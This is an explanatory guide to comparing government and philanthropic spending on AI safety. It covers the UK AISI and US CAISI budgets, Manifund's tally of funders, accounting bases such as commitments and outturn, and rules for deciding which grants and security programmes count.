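# How to compare public and philanthropic spending on AI safety

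## The spending figures and what each one measures

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or by acting against the intentions of the people who run them. It includes technical research, testing new models, policy work and training people for these jobs. Governments and philanthropic funders each pay for part of this work. AI companies also pay for their own safety teams, but that spending falls outside a comparison of public and philanthropic money.

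Donors compare public and philanthropic spending to see whether public money already covers the work they might support. Researchers want to know how much of their field would still be funded if one large donor withdrew. Advocates of bigger public budgets need a baseline. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations cited current US public spending in a letter asking House appropriators to increase it.

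### The first comparison

Two government institutes are the obvious starting points for public spending. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its funding on its website as £66m per financial year, or about $88m at $1.34 to the pound. That rate is implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120m to $161m in October 2026. In the United States, Congress directed up to $10m to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) for fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Funding for the two institutes comes to about $98m.

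For philanthropy the handiest source is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that also circulates on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people in the field. The November 2026 edition has a column for dollars donated in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409m of it, Longview Philanthropy for $60m, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $35m and Macroscopic for $30m. Smaller funders add about $32m, which brings the column to roughly $566m. (An earlier edition rounded Coefficient to $400m, for a total nearer $550m.)

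Philanthropy therefore appears to outspend government by about 5.8 to 1, but most of that gap comes from Coefficient. Without it, the philanthropic total falls to $157m and the ratio to 1.6 to 1. AISI's figure is larger than that of any philanthropic funder except Coefficient.

The arithmetic is correct, but the amounts in it are of different kinds.

| Body | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
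| AISI | £66m (about $88m) | Stated yearly funding of an institute that does research and also makes grants |
| US CAISI | up to $10m | A ceiling that Congress set for one fiscal year |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | Grants that its public lists place in 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | Money it directed, much of it belonging to other donors |
| SFF | $35m | Grants it recommended |
| Macroscopic | $30m | A round figure, with no count of grants behind it |
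| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | An outside estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | The announced size of one grant programme |
| Manifund | $6m | Donations through its own platform |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | Grants in a public database |

The rows also cover different twelve-month periods. The UK financial year runs from April to March, the US fiscal year runs from October to September, and the bulletin uses calendar years. Only three months of US fiscal 2026 fall inside 2025, and the spending act that provided the $10m was not signed until 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

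### The bodies behind the figures

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff, more than 100 of them technical, test leading AI models before and after release, study ways to make them safer and fund outside researchers. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Older descriptions, including the source of the £66m figure, still place it in the former department. In October 2026, AISI was evaluating the newest generation of models after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). That month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan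 for AI* (2026) added £120m for AISI, so the £66m figure predates its latest expansion.

US CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Congress funds it to advance AI research, standards and testing. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such an authorisation permits later funding, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

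Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs some of its own funds. SFF organises grant rounds in which part-time recommenders propose how to distribute donors' money. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare and work on democracy.

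The smaller funders range from Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, to Manifund itself, an online platform where donors choose among public project proposals. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 by Manifund's count, but Manifund expects it to give $250m in 2026.

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the column's total, so any dependence on a few donors is largely dependence on one couple. A version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* posted on LessWrong earlier in 2026 said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

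### One grant, three amounts

The rows differ because of a few accounting distinctions, which are easier to see with invented organizations than with real ones. Suppose a foundation, Alder, gives money to a research group, Birch. Alder is the funder because it provides the money, and Birch is the performer because it does the work. The money Alder gives Birch is an external grant.

The example also includes a government institute, Cedar, with a budget of 5m, the amount the legislature lets it spend this year. Cedar plans to spend 4m on its own staff, equipment and running costs, and to give 1m to universities. The 4m is in-house spending, for which Cedar is both funder and performer. Hiring goes slowly, so by the end of the year Cedar has spent 3.5m in-house and 1m on grants. The total of 4.5m is its outturn, the amount a government body actually spent according to its accounts, whereas anyone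 who quoted Cedar's spending during the year would have given the 5m budget.

A cloud company then offers Birch computing credits with a list price of 0.5m. This is an in-kind contribution, meaning that Birch receives computing rather than cash. The credits may cost the company far less than 0.5m to provide, and Birch might never have bought that much computing at full price.

Alder's grant to Birch is worth 3m over three years. Alder signs the agreement in November of year 1 and pays 1m each December in years 1, 2 and 3. Birch needs time to hire, so the work starts in January of year 2 and costs 1m a year.

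| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (what Alder promises) | 3m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3m |
| Disbursement (what Alder pays out) | 1m | 1m | 1m | 0 | 3m |
| Use (what Birch spends on the work) | 0 | 1m | 1m | 1m | 3m |

For year 1, the same grant is 3m in Alder's announcement, 1m in its bank records and nothing in Birch's research spending. All three figures are correct. The rows have the same total over four years, so the choice between them would hardly matter for a funder that gave the same amount every year.

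The choice of measure matters a lot when a funder is growing. Suppose Alder signs a second grant in November of year 2, for 6m on the same terms. Its commitments for year 2 are 6m. Its disbursements are 3m, made up of 1m on the old grant and 2m on the new one. The work under way that year costs 1m, a sixth of the commitments.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Manifund expects Coefficient's funding to rise from $409m in 2025 to $1bn in 2026, though the second figure covers catastrophic risks in general. Comparing a fast-growing funder's commitments with a government institute's yearly budget will tend to overstate philanthropy's share of the work done in that year.

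Real grants show the same gaps. In 2025 Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6m to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety. A tally by year of award would count the whole sum in 2025, while an even split over the three years would count about $8.5m. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30m in funding commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. This figure is a performer's report of commitments, not a measure of what FAR.AI received or spent that year. The gap is wider at the OpenAI Foundation, which had approved more than $750m in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200m, according to a September 2026 Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund.

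Some figures, such as SFF's totals, count grants that have been recommended but not yet committed. SFF's donors then carry out the recommendations. In October 2026 SFF withdrew one recommendation a few days after publishing it, when a smaller, faster grant to the same person had already gone out. It also revised the total for its main 2026 round from $64.58m to $63.13m within weeks. These changes are small, but they show that a recommended grant may not be paid.

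### How Manifund compiled the philanthropic column

The bulletin is for people looking for funding, places to donate or jobs in grantmaking. Its compiler says the numbers are often "best guesses based on public info" and gives the source of each in a note. The sources vary a good deal in quality.

The Coefficient figure is the best documented of the large ones. The compiler filtered the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds by year and added up the grants. SFF publishes its recommendations grant by grant, so its row is also easy to check. The Manifund row comes from the platform's donation data. The Schmidt Sciences row is the headline figure from the launch of a 27-project programme. The compiler based the Longview figure on a staff member's post saying the organisation had directed over $60m, and the Macroscopic figure on an EA Forum topic page. The figure for the AI Safety Tactical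 Opportunities Fund is an estimate from Trace, a grants database that Manifund also runs. Trace itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to the fund over the fund's lifetime.

Even a public grant list keeps changing. Coefficient adds grants after the fact and seems to re-date or reclassify others, since the 2025 total for the smaller of its two funds fell from $97m to $85m in two weeks in autumn 2026. The lists are also incomplete. Coefficient stated in September 2026 that it had committed $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, but its larger fund, which covers all of AI, lists only $324.3m for that year. A $160m grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026 was still missing from the database in November. The compiler does not know the total of Coefficient's unpublished grants, and no outsider could work it out from the lists.

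Other omissions come from the table's design. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, has a dash for 2025, although it reported deploying more than $30m in its first 18 months. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and grantmaking nonprofit, published eight grants worth $7.08m for 2025, but it appears only in a list of funders outside the table. All of these gaps make the column's total too low.

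The table also overstates some spending. The SFF row counts all of SFF's giving, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted the 89 organisations that SFF recommended that year, put the AI share at 86%. Counting only that share would reduce the row from $35m to about $30m. The compiler also warns that some money appears in more than one row, because certain funders give through others, but does not expect this to change the overall picture much.

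The bulletin is still a useful source, because it explains its methods and a reader can trace most of the money to named grants. The $566m is best read as a rough total of publicly visible giving in 2025, measured mostly when funders made or recommended their grants. It could easily be wrong by tens of millions of dollars either way.

### What government documents record

Government funding is more formally documented, but the amounts change between stages of the budget process. In the United States, the first stage is the agency's request. NIST (2025) requested $831.9m for fiscal 2026, and Congress gave it $1.85bn, more than twice as much. Treating the request as a record of spending would therefore understate the agency's spending by about $1bn.

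In the statement accompanying the appropriations act, Congress directed "no less than" $55m to NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to" $10m to expand NIST's AI efforts through US CAISI. The centre could therefore receive less than $10m under this instruction. The $10m may also not be the centre's whole budget, because it is meant to "expand" existing efforts. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories described the $10m as "allocated" to the centre, which leaves out that it is a maximum.

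An appropriation is only permission to spend. Agencies under the act had to produce spending plans within 45 days, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented on 27 March, showed the agency's fiscal 2026 plan as under review within the executive branch, when the fiscal year was almost half over. For fiscal 2027, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December 2026, with final amounts under negotiation. Fiscal 2026 is therefore the latest year with a settled US figure.

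The last figure is outturn, the amount actually spent. UK departments report it in annual accounts after the financial year ends, and a public auditor checks them. This is better evidence of spending than anything in the philanthropic column, since nobody audits the bulletin and several of its rows rest on a sentence in a post or a job advertisement. But the accounts arrive months late and cover whole departments, so a body the size of AISI may not have its own line. AISI also moved between departments in July 2026, so anyone tracking its spending over time will have to use both departments' accounts.

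The £66m is a round yearly amount from the institute's website, not a record of actual spending. The website also lists, separately, more than £15m in grants and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5bn. Some of the money AISI hands out comes from private sources. Its Alignment Project, a fund for outside research, pools more than £27m from several backers, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

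One advantage of public plans is that they are harder to abandon than philanthropic ones. Under the US act, agencies need the approval of the congressional committees to cut or redirect money for a listed programme, whereas a foundation can change its plans freely. Longview's hiring materials once gave a target of $200m for 2026, and the page is no longer on its website.

### The order of the steps

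Correcting for these differences one at a time makes the comparison sounder. The order matters because deciding what counts can remove sums that would otherwise need converting, and because amounts of different kinds are very hard to separate once they are added together.

1. Scope. Write down a scope rule, which is a rule saying what work counts as AI safety, and apply it equally to government budgets and to grant lists. This is also the point at which to separate safety work from wider security and standards programmes.
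2. Period. Choose one twelve-month period and convert multi-year announcements and grants to it.
3. Cost basis and source. Decide whether to count commitments, disbursements or outturn, and take each number from the document that comes closest to that basis. Then set in-house spending against external grants on like terms, and count money that passes through two funders only once.
4. In-kind value. Estimate what donated computing and model access are worth, and keep the result apart from cash.
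5. Total. Add up each side, with a range wherever the sources allow more than one answer, and only then work out a ratio.

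## Deciding which work counts as AI safety

A definition of AI safety spending has to specify, separately, which harms and which activities count. It could include every kind of harm but only technical research, or only catastrophic harm but every activity from laboratory work to lobbying. Funders' categories seldom specify both, so anyone adding up grants has to make both choices and write them down.

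### Writing the rule

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research with staff from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote a detailed rule for counting AI safety papers. The rule defines AI safety research as research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. It also lists topics that usually do or don't count, and requires papers to address safety directly. It excludes papers of unclear relevance and papers on making AI more accurate in general, although accuracy has some bearing on reliability. Staff tested the definition on real articles and revised it over several rounds before training a model to apply it.

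A rule for grants needs similar parts, plus one for grants that pay for several things at once:

1. Harms. Say whether the rule covers only extreme risks, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of control over AI systems, or also present-day harms such as discrimination.
2. Activities. List the kinds of work that count, and name the ones that do not.
3. Directness. Require that reducing those harms be the main purpose of the work. A looser test, such as "could help", lets in almost anything.
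4. Mixed grants. Decide whether to assign the whole grant by its main purpose, split it by budget, or report a range.
5. Unclear cases. Choose a default before looking at the amounts.

Reviewers should classify each grant by its description, because titles can mislead. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an online post, sorted one funder's grants by topic based mostly on the grants' names, and it warns readers to expect errors. A second person should independently label a sample of the grants, since disagreements usually point to a gap in the classification rule.

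A funder's own categories help in finding grants but cannot replace the rule. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) filed a $10.08m grant to the Forecasting Research Institute under forecasting, not AI. A search limited to AI categories would miss this grant, including any part of it spent on questions about AI.

### The disputed categories

Technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is the least disputed category. Open Philanthropy gave the research group Timaeus $1,557,000 in two grants to study how training data and model design affect the way models behave in new situations. It wrote that the work "could lead to" applications in alignment. Because the benefit is uncertain even in this category, a rule for deciding what counts as AI safety has to go by the purpose of the work rather than its results.

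Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave New York University $2,077,350 for a benchmark of language models' cybersecurity skills. Supporters can point to *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), in which Coefficient Giving reports that developers' pre-release tests now regularly include Cybench, a similar benchmark it funded at Stanford. The objection in *Brief analysis* is that measuring a dangerous system neither prevents anyone from building it nor makes anyone act on the result. Whether to count evaluations greatly affects the total, because they made up 68% of the technical safety grants that the post counted for 2024.

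Governance research and policy advocacy are hard to separate in practice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11,510,081 over two years for work on policy, standards and the control of computing power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, which copies the funder's entry. The Center for Responsible Innovation received $3m over two years from Open Philanthropy for issue promotion, policy research and education. Both grants are general support, which recipients can spend as they choose. Anyone who counts policy research but not advocacy as AI safety therefore needs a breakdown that the grant record does not contain.

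Training and field-building grants pay for people and places, which may or may not lead to research later. Trajectory Labs in Toronto received about $250,000 for office space and events. MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers, received $660,000 for one cohort's research projects, and that grant could count as either research or training.

Forecasting counts as AI safety work when it shows people which AI risks to prepare for. But forecasters also develop general methods that apply equally well to elections, so whether a forecasting grant counts must depend on the grant's purpose.

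AI welfare concerns harm to AI systems rather than harm by them, so it falls outside the usual meaning of safety, but some funders include it. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists digital sentience, the possibility that software has experiences, among the subjects it supports, though it expects to make few such grants. Longview Philanthropy says its AI team helped start the field of digital sentience in 2025. Longview's announced total for that year also covers its nuclear weapons programme, so the $60m in Manifund's bulletin is probably too high for AI safety alone.

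Some safety research also makes AI more capable or more useful. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, granted $5m to the nonprofit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. Coefficient has supported Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct and has since become a start-up. Excluding all work with a commercial use would remove too much, including some of the best-known alignment methods. A better rule is to require other evidence of a safety purpose when the work would also make sense to a funder with no interest in safety.

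### Coefficient Giving under two rules

Manifund's figure of $409m for Coefficient in 2025 combines two funds. The larger, Navigating Transformative AI ($324.3m), covers technical safety, governance and policy, and capacity building, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a repost of the fund's description.

The other $85m comes from Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, which supports work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. That includes strengthening the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In May 2024, for example, the fund paid spin-out costs connected with the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Longterm Wiki. Much of the fund's other work, such as fellowships for AI researchers, fits a broad definition of AI safety. Excluding the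 whole fund would reduce the 2025 total by about a fifth, so whether it is included is not the main reason that counts of Coefficient's giving differ.

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, uses a narrower rule. It includes research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. McAleese counted about $46m from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and $336m over the funder's history, or 12% of its total giving. He counted somewhat more than this rule describes, since his 2023 examples include a training programme and $6.9m for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

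The bulletin's figure for 2025 ($409m) is almost nine times McAleese's for 2023 ($46m), partly because spending grew and partly because the bulletin counts a broader range of work. Coefficient's own statements help to roughly separate these two effects, because they give figures for intermediate years and definitions. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put the funder's commitments to technical AI safety research in 2024 at roughly $50m. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168m for 2024 and $351m for 2025, both for technical safety, security and field-building. When these figures are placed between $46m and $409m, each step changes mainly the year or mainly the definition of AI safety work.

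| Step | From | To | Multiplied by | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2023 count to technical research in 2024 | $46m | $50m | 1.09 | Year |
| Add security and field-building, 2024 | $50m | $168m | 3.36 | Scope |
| Same rule, 2024 to 2025 | $168m | $351m | 2.09 | Year |
| All public grants in both funds, 2025 | $351m | $409m | 1.17 | Scope |

Growth multiplies the figure by about 2.3 (1.09 × 2.09), and the wider scope multiplies it by about 3.9 (3.36 × 1.17). Scope accounts for $134m of the $363m gap if the rule is widened before growth is applied, and $305m if it is widened afterward. The average is about $219m, so scope explains roughly 60% of the gap and growth 40%.

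The step from 2023 to 2024 is the weakest because McAleese and Berger used different rules. If Coefficient's giving, measured by a constant rule, had doubled in that year too, scope would explain only about a third of the gap. Such a doubling seems unlikely for technical research, since *Brief analysis* found that technical grants other than evaluations fell from $43.4m in 2023 to a projected $10.8m in 2024.

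Estimates differ even for grants labelled "technical AI safety". *Brief analysis* counted $28m of such grants for 2024, against Berger's $50m. The post appeared before the year was over, which accounts for some of the difference. It also relied on Open Philanthropy's public database, which Berger notes generally omits grants the organisation advised for donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Across all causes, other donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024.

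Ratios are as unreliable as totals when sources don't state which work they count as AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9bn to $15bn in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450m to $750m for AI safety. Manifund's column reaches only $566m for 2025, even though the largest funder doubled its giving that year. The two estimates almost certainly define AI safety differently.

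Whether tracking AI progress counts as safety work was a minor question in 2023, but the answer could now change a year's total by tens of millions of dollars. Coefficient's 2026 grants include a three-year, $68m renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That grant is larger than McAleese's whole Open Philanthropy total for 2023.

### How research mappings draw the line

Researchers who count safety papers face the same problem, and they publish their methods in more detail than most funders do. ETO's rule covers a broad range of harms and includes work on bias, explainability and resistance to faulty or malicious inputs, as well as alignment. It covers a narrower range of activities, since public policy research is less likely to qualify. Coefficient's AI fund does roughly the opposite, concentrating on catastrophic risk but paying for policy work and training.

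ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. It defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It put discrimination in a separate ethics class and the reliability of ordinary models in another class. The safety share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and averaged 3.1% over the six years.

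Silva's rule is narrower than ETO's but produces a higher share, mostly because the two studies divide by different pools of papers. A 2% share implies that ETO's pool holds more than two million English-language articles from across AI. Silva's pool is about a thirtieth of that size and covers only conferences where much of the technical safety work appears. Silva's data also run two years later, into a period of fast growth. Removing medical uses of AI, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts at roughly 10% of AI research, would raise ETO's share only from 2% to about 2.2%, so they explain little of the difference.

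*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word linked to a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers, and following the references of 11 influential papers added 117. The researchers then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, or 14% of those found. The study did not calculate safety's share of all AI research.

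The search terms affect what such a review finds. The largest group of papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* deals with noisy data and outliers, as expected from a search for "robust". Silva's rule would put many of these papers in the reliability class. The search would also have missed any interpretability paper that used none of the three safety words.

These percentages should not replace spending data. If a public agency has a $1bn AI research budget and no list of safety grants, multiplying the budget by ETO's share gives $20m for safety, while using Silva's share for 2025 gives $64m. Neither estimate reflects what the agency funded, and papers vary enormously in cost.

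### The case for each rule

The best argument for a narrow rule is that different people can apply it to different funders and get similar answers. A narrow rule also keeps the total focused on the problem many donors care about. McAleese chose his rule because he considers research on advanced AI risks more neglected and more important in the long term. Coefficient's call for governance proposals, as reposted by Granted AI, similarly excludes work that isn't likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI.

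Critics reply that using a narrow rule means deciding whose injuries matter. Direct harms to society come up in 11% of the safety papers that Silva examined and in 78% of the ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because each paper could have only one class and the definition of ethics already included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore normally be classed as ethics. Silva's separate review of 254 papers focused on race is better evidence of a real division between the fields, because only three of them described racial harm in safety terms.

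A narrow rule also skews the comparison between public and philanthropic money. The large philanthropic funders organise their AI grants around catastrophic risk and public research agencies mostly do not, so a rule based on catastrophic risk will include most of the philanthropic money and exclude much of the public money. McAleese's estimate for academic research outside the main safety funders shows how much the total depends on who is counted. It ranges from $220,000 a year, if only academics connected with effective altruism count, to $64m if other academics are included. His best guess was about $1m.

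The argument for a broad rule is that present-day harms and governance are safety problems in the ordinary sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare AI safety with safety engineering in aviation and medicine, where engineers deal with everyday failures as well as disasters. They add that many methods address both kinds of failure, and that tying safety to existential risk could drive away researchers who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe.

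A broad rule for what counts as AI safety is hard to limit. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, announced £117m (about $150m at the time) for doctoral training in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one priority, alongside health, defence and the creative industries. Counting the whole sum as safety spending would add more than three times McAleese's 2023 figure for Open Philanthropy, mostly for students working on something else. For this reason, some readers of McAleese's overview wanted stricter terms. One commenter would keep "AI safety" for research and development and call the wider set of activities "AI risk mitigation".

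Neither rule is right for every purpose, so a comparison should report two totals. A core total is the better guide to how much money goes into making advanced AI systems themselves safer. A wide total is better for judging how many people and organisations depend on a funder. The following wording would work for both:

- **Core:** technical research or testing whose main purpose is to reduce extreme harm from advanced AI systems.
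- **Wide:** everything in the core, plus governance research, advocacy, training, forecasting and AI welfare work with a stated AI purpose, and research on present-day harms such as bias. Unclear grants count only if the funder files them under AI risk.

General movement-building and ordinary product development do not count as AI safety work. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards programmes need a further test because only part of their work concerns AI.

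### Six grants under both rules

The following six grants come from the Open Philanthropy database. The amounts are full awards, before any adjustment for grants that last several years.

| Grant | Core | Wide | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, operating expenses | $1,557,000 | $1,557,000 | Alignment research |
| New York University, cybersecurity benchmark | $2,077,350 | $2,077,350 | Tests for a dangerous ability |
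| SeedAI, general support | $0 | $1,610,178 | Policy on AI testing |
| ERA, AI fellowships | $0 | $2,344,072 | Training |
| Speculative Technologies, leadership training | $0 | $500,000 | Unclear, but filed under AI risk |
| FutureSearch, automating forecasting questions | $0 | $0 | Filed under forecasting, with no AI purpose in the title |
| **Total** | **$3,634,350** | **$8,088,600** | |

The wide total is 2.2 times the core total. Four of the six decisions are fairly easy. For example, Longterm Wiki's *SeedAI — General Support* describes the grant as funding both policy approaches to AI testing and technologies that reduce risk, which places it outside the core. The two doubtful cases are the smallest. Open Philanthropy listed the Speculative Technologies grant under risks from advanced AI, but the grant's title mentions only leadership training. Leaving it out would lower the wide total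 by 6%, and including FutureSearch would raise the total by 4%.

A large mixed grant has a much bigger effect. In September 2025 FAR.AI received $28,675,000 over three years for technical researchers, a fellowship programme and a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant is more than three times as large as the other six combined, and its description gives no breakdown. Adding it brings the wide total to $36.8m. The core total becomes $32.3m if the whole grant counts as technical research and stays at $3.6m if none of it does, so the wide total could be from 1.1 to 10 times the core total. The higher core figure is likely to be closer, because technical research comes first in the description and is probably the largest part. The core total should still be given as a range unless FAR.AI provides a budget for the grant.

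## Separating safety work from security and standards budgets

Government budgets rarely have a line called "AI safety". The money is usually part of a larger programme for security or technical standards, and only some of that programme may concern the dangers of AI. An analyst can separate the safety part by breaking the budget into the smallest lines that have a published amount, then checking what each line mainly pays for.

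Most budget lines fall into one of three categories. Model safety work makes AI systems themselves safer, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities, and belongs in the core total. Misuse defence protects people from someone who uses AI to cause harm, but doesn't change the AI system. It belongs in the wide total, and an example would be a service that screens DNA orders for AI-designed pathogens. AI-assisted defence uses AI against threats that would exist without AI, such as natural disease outbreaks, and belongs in neither total.

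### The UK package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury listed four programmes under the heading "AI Security". They total £415m, the figure in the headline of EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The table has five rows because the largest programme, a £165m biosecurity initiative, has two parts with separate amounts.

| Programme | Amount | What it pays for | Main category |
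|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120m | Testing new AI systems, research on their risks, technical standards | Model safety |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | AI tools to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments | AI-assisted defence |
| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | Defence against disease, with no stated use of AI |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy | AI-assisted defence |
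| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund | AI-assisted defence |

AISI is the only one of these bodies whose main job is to test AI models, and it gets 29% of the money. That percentage only roughly measures safety work, since AISI also studies ordinary crime committed with AI. All five amounts are announced totals, so the yearly amounts depend on the period each total covers.

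The biosecurity lab is the hardest to classify. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will use the most advanced AI to protect against a wide range of biological risks, including those that AI makes worse, so defending against misuse is part of its purpose. But its first tasks are to detect threats earlier and to develop vaccines and treatments faster, which would help against any pathogen. They don't include testing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200m, mostly in model credits, in addition to the government's £100m. The government also wants philanthropists to help fund the lab, and any foundation grant to it should go in the same category as the public money.

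The two cyber programmes will probably stop some attacks that use AI, because attackers have access to the same tools as defenders, but neither programme is limited to such attacks. The Treasury lists "emerging AI-enabled threats" alongside cyber and biological threats in its introduction to the four items. The Cyber Shield also includes early work on a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out new products. The stated aim of that work is to help bring AI agents into use in critical infrastructure, though some of it may involve keeping the agents safe.

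News coverage applied the label even more broadly. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, uses it in the headline for the whole package of about £600m. The items listed include £60m to invest in British companies, £18m for a chip design academy and £30m for regional mayors. They add up to £621m, of which AISI's share is 19%, so treating the headline figure as safety spending would overstate the money for AISI about fivefold.

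An error of this size can reverse the comparison with philanthropy. In the first comparison, the two institutes' funding came to about $98m, against $566m from philanthropy. Adding the full £415m, or about $556m, would raise the public total to $654m, more than philanthropy's. Adding only AISI's £120m would raise it to $259m, less than half of philanthropy's. Neither total is a proper yearly figure, but they differ only in which spending they include.

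### NIST's $55m

American spending is harder to separate because the budget has fewer lines. For fiscal 2026 it has only the $55m minimum for NIST's AI work and, within that, the $10m maximum for US CAISI. Both amounts come from an explanatory statement, not the text of the law, but the act gives that statement the same effect on how agencies allocate the money as a joint statement from House and Senate negotiators (Congressional Record, 2026). The statement's wording is therefore the best available evidence of what Congress meant the money for.

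The passage that Federal Budget IQ quotes does not itemise the remaining $45m or more. It describes the full $55m as funding for "ongoing" work, which suggests that the remainder mostly supports NIST's existing AI programmes. Among these, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories mention technical standards, test methods and the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's guide to managing AI risks for organisations. NIST also has centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that these centres would carry out two efforts under the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation.

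Some of this work fits the wide definition of AI safety. The risk framework probably does, but helping manufacturers use AI does not. No published breakdown shows how much of the $45m, if any, goes to either activity, so the wide total for this line could be anywhere from $10m to $55m if US CAISI gets its full amount.

Lawmakers' descriptions suggest that safety is not the main purpose of the whole $55m. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research at NIST and two other agencies as a way to "enhance American competitiveness", alongside quantum and weather research. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation also relies heavily on competitiveness, although several of its signatories work on AI safety. Competitiveness may simply be the argument that persuades appropriators.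 Even so, this evidence does not justify counting the $55m as safety money under a scope rule based on stated purpose.

*NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) applies the safety label to the whole $55m. That is 5.5 times the $10m for US CAISI, and the true multiple could be higher because the $55m is a minimum and the $10m is a maximum. Using $55m instead of $10m in the first comparison would cut philanthropy's lead from 5.8:1 to about 4:1.

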